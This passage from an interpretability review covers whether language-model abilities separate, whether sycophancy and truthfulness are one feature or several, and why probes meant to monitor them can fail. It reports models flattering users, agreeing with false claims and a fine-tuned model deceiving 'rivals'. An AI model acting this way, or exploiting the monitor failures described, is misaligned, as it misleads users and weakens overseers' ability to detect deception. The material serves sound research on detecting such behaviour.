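Language was by far the most separate domain, both in how altering it affected other domains and in how altering them affected it. Altering one language ability affected other language tasks 44 times as much as tasks in other domains. The ratio was about 11 for formal reasoning and about 4 for physical and social reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference between effects inside and outside the domain was not statistically significant in either direction.

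This method can miss some of the abilities a neuron supports. Suppose a neuron supports both grammar and arithmetic, but has the same activation for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16. Replacing one activation with the other changes nothing, so the neuron would seem not to matter for arithmetic. Setting it to zero or to its average activation would reveal the damage to arithmetic. Han and colleagues tried both in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, and scores in other domains still fell by only 0.3 to 1.3 points on average, which suggests that few of the neurons they chose were of this kind.

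The effects within each domain were also smaller in the same check. Altering language neurons with the original method lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 points, but replacing their activations with averages lowered it by only 6.2 points, and replacing them with zeros lowered it by 8.5. Much of the original drop therefore came from giving the model misleading information rather than from losing the neurons.

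The separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers alter. In the same model, altering the top 0.05% lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. For the top 5%, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6 points. The most important neurons for an ability are fairly specific to it, but many of the less important ones also serve other abilities.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap even if the model did no reasoning. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, provides a check on this because it was right on 77% of the language pairs but at most 9% of the pairs in each reasoning domain. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Measures of prompt similarity also recovered the four domains much less accurately than neuron overlap did.

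### Running one task on another task's circuit

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used a form of restoration test to check whether the parts of a model that are enough for one task are also enough for another. They tested five models of about 2 billion to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks.

The researchers found a circuit for each task, which in their main experiments was the 2.5% of connections between the model's parts that mattered most. They then ran a second task in which only those connections carried activations from the real question. All the others carried activations from an altered question with a different answer. The score is

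(m − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀),

where m is the model's preference for the correct answer in this mixed run, m₁ is its preference when it reads only the real question, and m₀ is its preference when it reads only the altered one. If m₁ is 6, m₀ is −4 and m is 3.5, the score is 7.5/10, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully restores the model's preference, and a score of 0 means that it does not help.

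The tasks vary the input and the required operation separately. For example, the model was given 2 * 1 + 3 and had to either calculate it or spell it out in words. The circuits for these two tasks were not very similar, even though the input was the same. Calculating with digits and calculating with number words used more similar circuits. Circuits for language tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", generally did poorly on arithmetic, and arithmetic circuits did poorly on language.

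The researchers also compared two tasks that seemed likely to share a circuit, because both require the models to work out which parts of an expression belong together. The arithmetic task was to find the first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5. The language task was to recognise that "many" goes with "students" in "many students study", while "often" goes with "study" in "students often study". Neither circuit could do the other task, but the circuit for finding the first term also didn't fully work for ordinary calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models may not calculate step by step as people do. If so, ordinary arithmetic may not involve this kind of parsing, and the comparison can't show whether the models would use the same circuit to parse arithmetic and language.

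They also warn that circuits with few connections in common may not be independent, because a small number of shared connections can account for much of their performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also calculate reasonably well. A circuit's failure on another task doesn't establish independence either. Arithmetic might need part of the language circuit together with other connections, in which case the language circuit alone would fail at arithmetic even though the two tasks share that part. Removing the language circuit and measuring arithmetic would detect this. Han and colleagues ran experiments closer to that test and also found language and formal reasoning largely separate.

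### Reading and writing

*Reading Without a Reader* reports that two other abilities are entangled in a model. In people, brain damage can destroy reading and spare writing, or the reverse. The paper looks for a similar division between a model's "reading code", the table of numbers that turns tokens into activations, and its "writing code", the table that turns the final activation into scores for the next token. It presents the comparison with the brain as an analogy.

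GPT-2 uses one table for both jobs, so the codes are identical by design. The Pythia models learn two separate tables. An entanglement index combines several measures of how similar the tables are, such as whether the words closest to "dog" in one are also closest to it in the other. The index is 0 for two unrelated random tables and 1 for identical ones. In six Pythia models, it was between 0.23 and 0.35. In one of them, the tables became more alike early in training and then somewhat less alike.

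The resemblance between Pythia's two tables is weak evidence of entanglement in the sense of shared channels. The tables are separate sets of weights, so a researcher could change either one without changing the other. They probably resemble each other because both have to represent the same words. Similarly, T1R1 and T1R2 are related proteins, but mice can lose either one and keep the other.

The paper also tried to test behaviour, but withdrew the results: a statistic linking comprehension to production, and another linking that statistic to the similarity of the tables. It counted a model as comprehending a word if the model gave that word a higher probability than one wrong alternative, and as producing the word if the model gave it the highest probability in the whole vocabulary. A one-token word with the highest probability must also be more probable than the alternative, so a model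 can't produce such a word without comprehending it. For these words, half of the double dissociation is therefore impossible by definition.

A second attempt removed one part of the model at a time and compared the damage to the two abilities. Some removals did far more damage than others, so the measures meant to detect selective damage mostly measured overall damage. In GPT-2, the largest loss in production was more than 100 times the median.

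The paper also found that comprehension damage and production damage were correlated, at 0.22 to 0.48, but the two scores shared a term. Comprehension was scored as a − b and production as a − c, where a is the log probability of the correct word, b that of the wrong alternative and c that of the model's top choice. If a removal lowers a by 2 and leaves b and c unchanged, both scores fall by 2, even if the model uses different parts for the two abilities. Changes in a explained 96% of the variation in production damage and 57% of the variation in comprehension damage. Without the shared term, the correlation fell to 0.13.

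The paper also withdrew a comparison of models that have separate parts for reading and writing. Shuffling the words in each sentence barely changed the result, so the result did not depend on the sentences making sense.

It concludes that no two scores taken from the same next-token probabilities can separate reading from writing. No one has therefore yet tested whether a language model could lose one and keep the other. The problem affects any grid whose columns share a term. The studies of language and arithmetic avoid it by measuring each ability with different questions.

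### Do broad abilities separate more cleanly than single concepts?

Of the abilities tested, only language and formal reasoning are clearly easier to alter separately than single concepts. Altering language neurons had 44 times as much effect on language as on other abilities, while steering a single concept usually caused more unintended change in total than intended change. These figures are not directly comparable, because Han and colleagues divided the intended effect by the average effect on an unrelated task, and Mueller and colleagues divided it by the total effect on all unrelated values. Multiplying the average selectivity scores in the steering table by eight, to compare the intended change with the average unrelated one, gives ratios of about 2 to 7. The ratios for physical and social reasoning, about 4, fall within that range.

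The measurements also make side effects easier to miss for abilities than for concepts. Any side effect changes the log odds, but only one large enough to change an answer can lower accuracy. Han and colleagues used activations from real inputs, in much larger models, while Mueller and colleagues pushed single items far beyond their normal range.

The answer also depends on how researchers group abilities or tastes. In the grid of abilities, altering the neurons for subject-verb agreement can harm other language tasks, but this doesn't count against separation because all these tasks belong to one domain. If we treated each task as its own ability, the same 20-point drop would be evidence of entanglement. Similarly, many taste neurons that responded to both sweet and umami looked selective once Huang and Krimm put the two tastes in one appetitive category.

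*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for separate parts within language. Aphasia is a language disorder that brain damage can cause. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers searched 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal made the model's stories resemble one kind of speech or the other. In a typical pair of sets, 54% of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one. Across all the pairs, the overlap was about three times what chance would produce.

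The researchers also steered the models with directions from transcripts of real patients. The directions for the two disorders had typical cosines of 0.79 to 0.90, so they were mostly the same. But experts who read the models' answers to new prompts could often tell the two disorders apart, though an answer could receive both labels if the experts disagreed.

| Steered towards | Answers | Broca-like | Wernicke-like |
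|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 76 | 44 | 9 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 77 | 13 | 44 |

Each direction mainly produces its own disorder, even though the cosines between the directions are large. The small difference between them seems to be enough to change the type of speech. Removing the heads damaged language on new prompts but did not reliably produce either disorder. Broken grammar and fluent nonsense are therefore partly separable, but much less so than language and arithmetic.

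Han and colleagues suggest that abilities separate because a model often has to use several at once. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, an understanding of motives and knowledge of how bullets travel. If these computations shared neurons, they could interfere with one another, and learning one could damage another. This could explain why language is the most separate, since a model needs it for almost every text. But this explanation does not account for the results for single concepts, because every sentence in Mueller and colleagues' data had a voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and steering one still changed the others.

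Separation may also depend on how well a model can do a task. GPT-2 did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning it could not do, and the smaller Gemma model had a weaker mechanism for identifying countries than the larger one. If single concepts behave the same way, some of the entanglement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B could come from their size. Country swaps succeeded in Gemma-2-2B, which shows that even a small model can keep some narrow concepts apart, so a concept's breadth can't be the only factor.

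## Are sycophancy and truthfulness one feature each or several?

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them more than the facts justify. It is truthful when it states what is true, or at least what it has the information to recognise as true. Developers would like to monitor each by reading a single direction in the model's activations, which works only if each is a single feature. Taste researchers were similarly unsure whether umami was one taste quality, a mixture of the four accepted ones, or a loose name for several sensations in the mouth.

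### Agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, divided sycophancy into agreement and praise. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks, answering 5 is sycophantic agreement. Agreeing with a user who proposed 6 would be genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is a remark such as "You are brilliant", whichever answer the model gives.

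A model might also agree with a false claim because it can't give the right answer, so the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer when the user stated no opinion. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one and appear in at least 80% of 50 attempts. They also introduced the user as a professor, so that praise for subtracting 12 from 18 would clearly be undeserved.

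They used nine sets of questions, on arithmetic, cities, translations and other facts, and varied the truth of the user's claim independently of the praise. To get a direction for each behaviour, they took the average activation on replies that showed it and subtracted the average on all other replies. They scored the directions by AUROC, which is the chance that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one.

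In Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly rose again from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout.

A classifier's errors changed in the same way as the cosines, which can be misleading on their own. The table shows how the classifier sorted 10,000 replies of each kind in Llama-3.3-70B.

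| Actual reply | Layers 5–20: called sycophantic | Layers 5–20: called genuine | Layers 65–80: called sycophantic | Layers 65–80: called genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 5,763 | 4,213 | 9,251 | 749 |
| Genuine agreement | 5,072 | 4,914 | 579 | 9,421 |

In the early layers, the classifier distinguished agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but could barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement. The later layers contained the information needed to separate those two kinds.

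### Steering each behaviour

The researchers steered the model along each direction, one layer at a time, to test whether the behaviours could change independently. The table shows the average change in the intended behaviour, in percentage points, with the average of the largest side effect in brackets.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 (1.02) | 10.40 (1.51) | 7.09 (0.55) |
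| Genuine agreement | 8.67 (0.40) | 4.13 (0.24) | 7.55 (2.20) |
| Praise | 9.34 (0.42) | 3.86 (0.00) | 38.75 (7.89) |

These averages include layers where steering did very little. Depending on the model and the behaviour, steering changed the target behaviour by at least 3 points, and by at least three times the largest side effect, in between 11% and 63% of layers. Steering praise in LLaMA-3.1-8B had the largest effect on its target and also the largest side effect on agreement.

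The results for praise are good evidence that it is separate from agreement. The evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate from each other is weaker than it looks. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with practically every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. Genuine agreement had no room to rise in the first test, and sycophantic agreement had no room to fall in the second. A single "agree with the user" feature could therefore have produced both results.

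The researchers also used a harder set of questions, on which both behaviours could change somewhat. In one question, a user suspected that there was a secret military base under Denver Airport. The researchers did not check beforehand what the model knew. They steered Qwen3-30B at layer 46, with a multiplier of 32 instead of the 4 they had used before.

| Steering | Agreed with a false claim | Agreed with a true claim |
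|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Less sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| More sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Less genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| More genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Each direction mainly affected its own behaviour, which a single agreement feature would not explain. But the effects were small, at most 4.5 points even with the larger multiplier.

The researchers also tested conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false belief over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But the two kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals).

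In a removal test, Vennemeyer and colleagues deleted all the directions they had found for one behaviour and tried to detect the others. After they deleted the directions for sycophantic agreement, its AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.55, about the level of guessing, while praise remained easy to detect. Deleting either kind of agreement made the other harder to detect in the early layers but not in later ones. This test concerns what a probe can detect, but steering also stayed selective after they removed the other two behaviours' directions.

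The paper lists several limits. The study left out some sycophantic behaviours, such as emotional validation and accepting the user's framing of a question. It also had no natural test set for praise, and it covered only linear directions in the activations that pass from layer to layer.

### Could sycophantic agreement be a mixture?

These experiments rule out a single feature for all sycophancy, but they don't show that sycophantic agreement has a feature of its own. A model could instead represent only two things about its reply, whether it agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct, in perpendicular directions.

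| Reply | Agrees | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | +1 | −1 |
| Genuine agreement | +1 | +1 |
| Correct disagreement | −1 | +1 |
| Incorrect disagreement | −1 | −1 |

Let the model represent agreement at strength 1 and correctness at strength t. If all four replies are equally common, subtracting averages gives a sycophantic direction along (1, −t) and a genuine direction along (1, t). Their cosine is

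(1 − t²)/(1 + t²).

If an early layer barely represents whether the answer is correct, t might be 0.07, giving a cosine of 0.99. If correctness later becomes almost as strong as agreement, with t at 0.93, the cosine is 0.07. These are the two cosines measured in Qwen3-30B.

The mixture would also explain the selective steering. Adding the sycophantic direction pushes the model towards agreement and away from the correct answer. When the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, both effects favour the answer 5. When the user claims 6, the first effect favours 6 and the second works against it, so they can cancel. Subtracting the genuine direction pushes the model away from both agreement and the correct answer, so it agrees less with true claims, while the effects on false claims can cancel.

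A pair of directions for agreement and correctness can therefore describe the same replies just as well as a pair for the two kinds of agreement. Steering along two directions can't show which pair the model uses to produce its answers, so that evidence has to come from the parts of the model that produce the behaviour.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for those parts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used science questions that a model answered correctly unless the user suggested a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to influence the final token's activation at around layer 12, but the model did not start retrieving its answer until layer 17. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion. Removing them greatly reduced sycophantic agreement but barely affected accuracy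 when the user had given no opinion.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found attention heads that carry a signal that a statement is wrong, both when a model judges a claim and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%.

Together these results fit a mixture of two signals, one that pulls the answer towards the user's opinion and another that resists that pull when the opinion is false. But the main removal tests in the two studies used different models. Chen and colleagues also tested only false opinions, so they did not show that the same heads carry true opinions too.

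Sycophantic agreement may also have more than one cause. When the user worded the wrong answer differently, for instance by describing hydrogen without naming it, 8 of the 10 most influential early heads stayed the same. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", only 4 did. Some of the other heads seemed to suppress the model's original correct answer instead of promoting a particular wrong one.

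### Personality traits as ingredients

A different proposal also treats sycophancy as a mixture, but its ingredients are traits that psychologists use to describe people. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, used the HEXACO system, which describes personality with six broad traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They found a direction for each trait by contrasting prompts that express a lot of it with prompts that express little. One of their examples is

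sycophancy ≈ agreeableness − conscientiousness.

Different combinations of features could produce different kinds of sycophancy, such as deferential agreement or flattery to gain status. If so, developers could weaken the harmful features and keep the useful ones.

The evidence so far consists of cosine similarities in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to conscientiousness, so the results give little support to the example above. Jain and colleagues planned to add and remove the mixtures but had not yet done so.

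Even large cosines between trait directions and the sycophancy direction would not show that traits are the right components for describing sycophancy. If the trait directions were perpendicular and two of them had cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with sycophancy, those two would account for 0.36 + 0.09, or 45%, of the squared length of its direction. Directions for six arbitrary behaviours might account for as much. Erickson's students could describe tastes about as well with nonbasic standards as with basic ones, so a study of traits needs a similar comparison with arbitrary behaviours.

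The same researchers later used combinations of traits to define three kinds of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested Gemma-2-9B in 948 social situations, using a different system prompt to induce each kind. From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe identified the kind every time, while a classifier given only the replies was right 57.8% of the time.

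The probe could have separated the three kinds of sycophancy perfectly by detecting the different words in their system prompts. Without the prompts, a probe still reached 96.7%, but the situations in that test differed between kinds, and Jain and colleagues accept that the probe may have relied on regularities in the text of those situations. Removing the directions for one kind changed the model's output by less than 7%. The three kinds also shared one dominant direction and used largely the same attention heads. The results are better evidence for a common sycophancy feature with variations than for three separate features.

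### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Whether truthfulness is one feature or several has been harder to determine, because some researchers have found one direction that works across many subjects and others have found directions that fail outside the subject they came from. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested statements whose truth depends on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction or ethics. For example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in fiction.

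They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked a model science questions, then asked again after a user with an impressive biography had stated an answer. They counted the second reply as a lie if the model abandoned its first answer to match the user's. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted true statements as lies in this case because the user would expect false ones.

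In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. The probes transferred to some earlier tests of deception, including one where a model conceals insider trading. But on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, their AUROC was only about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank true and false statements in the wrong order.

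These failures come partly from the definitions. A perfect detector of true statements would have an AUROC of 0 on expectation-inverted lies, because those "lies" are true. The word "truthfulness" covers a statement's truth, its agreement with the model's earlier answer and its fit with what the user expects. In ordinary conversation these three properties usually coincide, so a probe can learn any of them.

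*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much this ambiguity can matter. The prompt gave a model the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. The model was supposed to report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either one.

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive every rival, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information was therefore still there, though the first result alone might suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, the second probe may have read a copy of the number in the prompt, and Jayabahu did not test whether the model used what the probe read.

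### Is there also a general truth direction?

Probes trained on one domain often failed on others, but a single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, including both kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. To separate the two, they trained a probe on all the domains, removed the direction it found, and repeated the process. After removing the general directions, they could still find directions that worked well in one domain but hardly better than guessing in the others.

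After the information about one kind of truth was erased, probes for the other kinds still worked in their own domains, but some no longer transferred to certain other domains. This revealed directions that some kinds of truth share and others don't. "Truthfulness" therefore looks more like a family of overlapping features than like one quality or a few separate ones.

The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a shared feature than it seems. If one direction responded only to false factual statements and another only to sycophantic lies, a probe that added the two readings would detect both, even if the model had no feature common to them. Similarly, a detector that added sweet and umami signals would find food that mice like, but this would not show that sweet and umami are one taste. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

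They also found that the geometry of two probes predicts how well one will work in the other's domain. Ordinary cosines explained 56% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.56). A cosine that takes account of how much the activations vary in each direction explained 98%. For probes with weights a and b, it is

a·(Σb) / √[(a·(Σa)) × (b·(Σb))],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. Suppose a is (1, 2) and b is (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is −0.6, so the probes seem to disagree. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, the adjusted cosine is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or 0.92. The probes disagree only about a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

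This formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the 98% less surprising. The second probe was trained on the test domain and separates its true and false examples almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well there. The calculation also needs a probe trained on the test domain, so developers can't use it to anticipate problems with a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of yet.

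When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, the specific directions on average raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and factual questions favour directions learned from facts. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the relative probability of the correct answer even more than the general direction did.

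### Sycophantic lies and factual errors

How differently a model represents sycophantic lies and other falsehoods seems to depend partly on its training. In the base versions of two Llama models, which were trained only to predict text, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the versions trained to act as assistants, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change could help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, though they did not test whether restoring the base model's geometry makes an assistant less sycophantic.

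Pandey found much more overlap between the two. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the heads that contributed most to sycophancy were also among those that contributed most to factual falsehood. These findings can both be right, because the same head can write different signals in different directions. When models agreed with opinions that have no right answer, they used many of the same heads, but the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

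Shared heads are a poor reason to treat two features as one, just as the shared protein T1R3 is a poor reason to treat sweet and umami as one taste. But silencing a shared head to remove one of the features could affect both sycophancy and the detection of errors.

### Probes that reverse on the word "not"

Even plain factual truth does not have one direction throughout a model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were almost perfect from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they reversed on negated statements, with an AUROC near 0. They would have rated "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false.

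A probe could separate true from false in plain statements by detecting whether the city and the country belong together, but it would then give the wrong answer whenever the statement contains "not". By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

Poulis and colleagues measured the change with two directions, one that reverses with negation and one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the other about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the non-reversing direction explained more. An earlier study concluded that truth occupies two dimensions, but it had examined only layer 12, and its result now seems to describe one stage in the model's processing.

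Asking "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the original in many layers. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in the same country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the model had to count cities in a list of five, though a probe trained on the counting task reached 0.82. The four models in the study had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

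### Why taste and agreement separate in opposite orders

In mice, most taste qualities are separate at the receptors, but their signals partly mix in the nerves, which fits the across-fibre pattern view. The models in these studies start with a shared signal for agreement and later separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement.

The difference probably comes from what each system has to detect. Sugar and quinine are different molecules, so proteins on the tongue can sort them directly. The reply "18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic only because the answer is 6, and the model has to do the subtraction to detect that. Similarly, the model has to combine "not" with the rest of a sentence before it can represent whether the statement is true.

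The taste cortex of rodents is a closer parallel, because its activity first reflects that something is on the tongue and only later which taste it is. In both the cortex and the models, an experimenter who records only at an early stage can find one signal where a later recording would find several.

The two agreement directions partly converge again after layer 30. This may be because both kinds of agreement end with the model repeating the user's answer, which could require similar representations in the last layers. Similarly, mice lick more for both sugar and umami, though they can tell the two apart.

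### What happens to a monitor with one direction?

A sycophancy monitor that reads an early layer would mostly detect agreement. Suppose a model agrees with users 1,000 times and 50 of these agreements are sycophantic. At the error rates for the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor would flag about 29 of the 50, along with 482 honest agreements. At the late-layer rates, it would flag about 46 of the 50 and 55 honest agreements. Even with a good direction, the monitor would flag more honest agreements than sycophantic ones, because honest agreements are 19 times as common in this example.

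A monitor for sycophantic agreement would miss most flattery, since praise has its own direction. Steering the model away from such agreement could leave the flattery unchanged. A monitor for praise might flag deserved praise as well as flattery, because Vennemeyer and colleagues did not separate the two.

They took up that question in a later study, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which counts praise as excessive only if it exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability justify. Praising a child for adding 5 and 5 may be reasonable, but the same words to a mathematics professor would be flattery. The amount of praise alone predicted human judgements of excess with an AUROC of 0.851, and adding context raised this to 0.919. Excessive praise also depended strongly on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but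 only 0.3% of replies about chemistry.

For truthfulness, a probe trained on factual statements would miss many sycophantic lies. A probe with reversed output would be worse than none, because it would flag honest statements and pass false ones. Flipping its sign would not help if the output is reversed only in some contexts, as it was for the early-layer probes with negation, because the flip would fix the negated statements and break the plain ones. A joint probe avoids these failures for the kinds of lie in its training data. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible, but warn that a new kind of deception may still go undetected.

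The choice of examples also determines what a sycophancy probe learns. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the assistant gives the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right", to a true claim and a false one, so the probe can't learn the label from the reply's wording. But because every reply in these pairs agrees with the user, a probe could score perfectly by detecting only whether the user's claim is false. Such a probe might also flag an assistant that politely corrects the user.

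In the training data for *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the examples without sycophancy are honest agreements, and others are replies that correct a false claim. A probe that detects only agreement misclassifies the honest agreements, and one that detects only a false claim misclassifies the corrections. To do well on both kinds of example, the probe has to detect agreement and falsehood together, whether the model represents that combination as one feature or as two.

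## Is there one correct list of basic features?

In the email example, researchers chose two concepts, politeness and formality, before running the tests. They could instead have chosen ceremony, which combines politeness and formality, and coldness, which combines rudeness and formality. This pair can describe every email that politeness and formality can, just as Erickson's surveyor could use north-east and north-west instead of north and east. If nothing favours one pair over the other, a model has no single list of basic features for researchers to find.

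### Rotating two factors by 45 degrees

Suppose that politeness, p, and formality, f, vary independently from email to email, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Rotating the axes by 45° gives

ceremony = (p + f)/√2

coldness = (f − p)/√2.

| Email | Politeness | Formality | Ceremony | Coldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and formal | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
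| Polite and informal | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Rude and formal | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Very polite and formal | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |

Ceremony and coldness each have a mean of 0 and a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of formality minus half the variance of politeness, which is 0. For normal factors mixed in this way, a covariance of 0 means they are independent. Ceremony and coldness therefore have the same distribution as politeness and formality, so you can't tell from any number of emails which pair is the original. But each pair is entangled with the other. Between the first and last rows of the table, politeness changes and formality stays the same, but ceremony and coldness both change.

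Other distributions can reveal the rotation. If politeness and formality were each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the emails would fill a square on a graph of the two. On a graph of ceremony and coldness, they would fill a diamond, so ceremony and coldness would not be independent. A researcher who knew that the true factors were independent could then rotate the diamond back.

This works only if rotations and other linear mixtures are the only possibilities. If curved mixtures are also allowed, one can convert the evenly spread factors to normally distributed ones, rotate them, and convert back. An email at (0.84, 0.84) becomes (1, 1), then (1.41, 0), and finally (0.92, 0.50). The new factors are still independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones.

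Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. There are infinitely many ways to turn any two or more continuous, independent factors into new factors with the same distribution, so that changing any one old factor almost always changes every new one. A method that has only the observations can't determine which set produced them, and if it separates one set cleanly, it must entangle the other.

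The theorem places no limits on how the factors produce the data, and real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To test existing methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six settings for each and 50 random seeds. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick good models without labels.

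### What can break the tie?

Sparse autoencoders rely on most features being absent from most inputs. If most emails are neutral in politeness, formality or both, most points on the graph lie on the two axes, and one non-zero number can describe each one. Describing the same emails by ceremony and coldness takes two non-zero numbers, because (2, 0) becomes (1.41, −1.41), so choosing the shorter description selects politeness and formality.

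Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that sparsity can single out one list. Their theorem applies when every activation is a sum of at most K features from a list of M, every combination of K features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths, and the directions are distinct enough for the features to be recoverable. Under these conditions, no other list of M features can describe the activations exactly with K features at a time. No list of any size can do so with fewer than K at a time, and a list shorter than M would sometimes need at least 2K.

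They compare this to inventing words. Someone who usually sees a tree beside a pavement might coin one word for the two together. To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement", and would save nothing. But if trees and pavements always occurred together, using the single word would make descriptions shorter and just as accurate, so sparsity would favour the wrong list.

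Even researchers who agree on the dictionary can disagree about which items are active. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is the sum of the first two at strength 1.4, or of the last two at strength 1. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that repeated training runs will nearly agree on both the dictionary and the active items under certain conditions, mainly that reconstruction is accurate, items active together have nearly perpendicular directions, and items occur in varied combinations.

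They designed an autoencoder to meet these conditions. On artificial data, two runs shared 99.7% of the items active in either. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, they shared only 37.5%, slightly less than the 39.8% for a standard autoencoder. A simpler change, letting items have negative strengths, raised the figure to 63.1%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

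Paired inputs provide a different kind of evidence. If an editor changes only the politeness of some emails and only the formality of others, each change lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), but it alters both ceremony and coldness. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that pairs of inputs that share some factors can get around Locatello's theorem. Pairs in which politeness and formality always changed together would not help.

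Pairs can also identify one factor and leave another ambiguous. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) considers images where researchers know only which pairs show the same car. This is enough to isolate the car's identity. But even with every possible image, the same code for whatever else varies, such as the viewpoint, could mean one angle for one car and a different angle for another.

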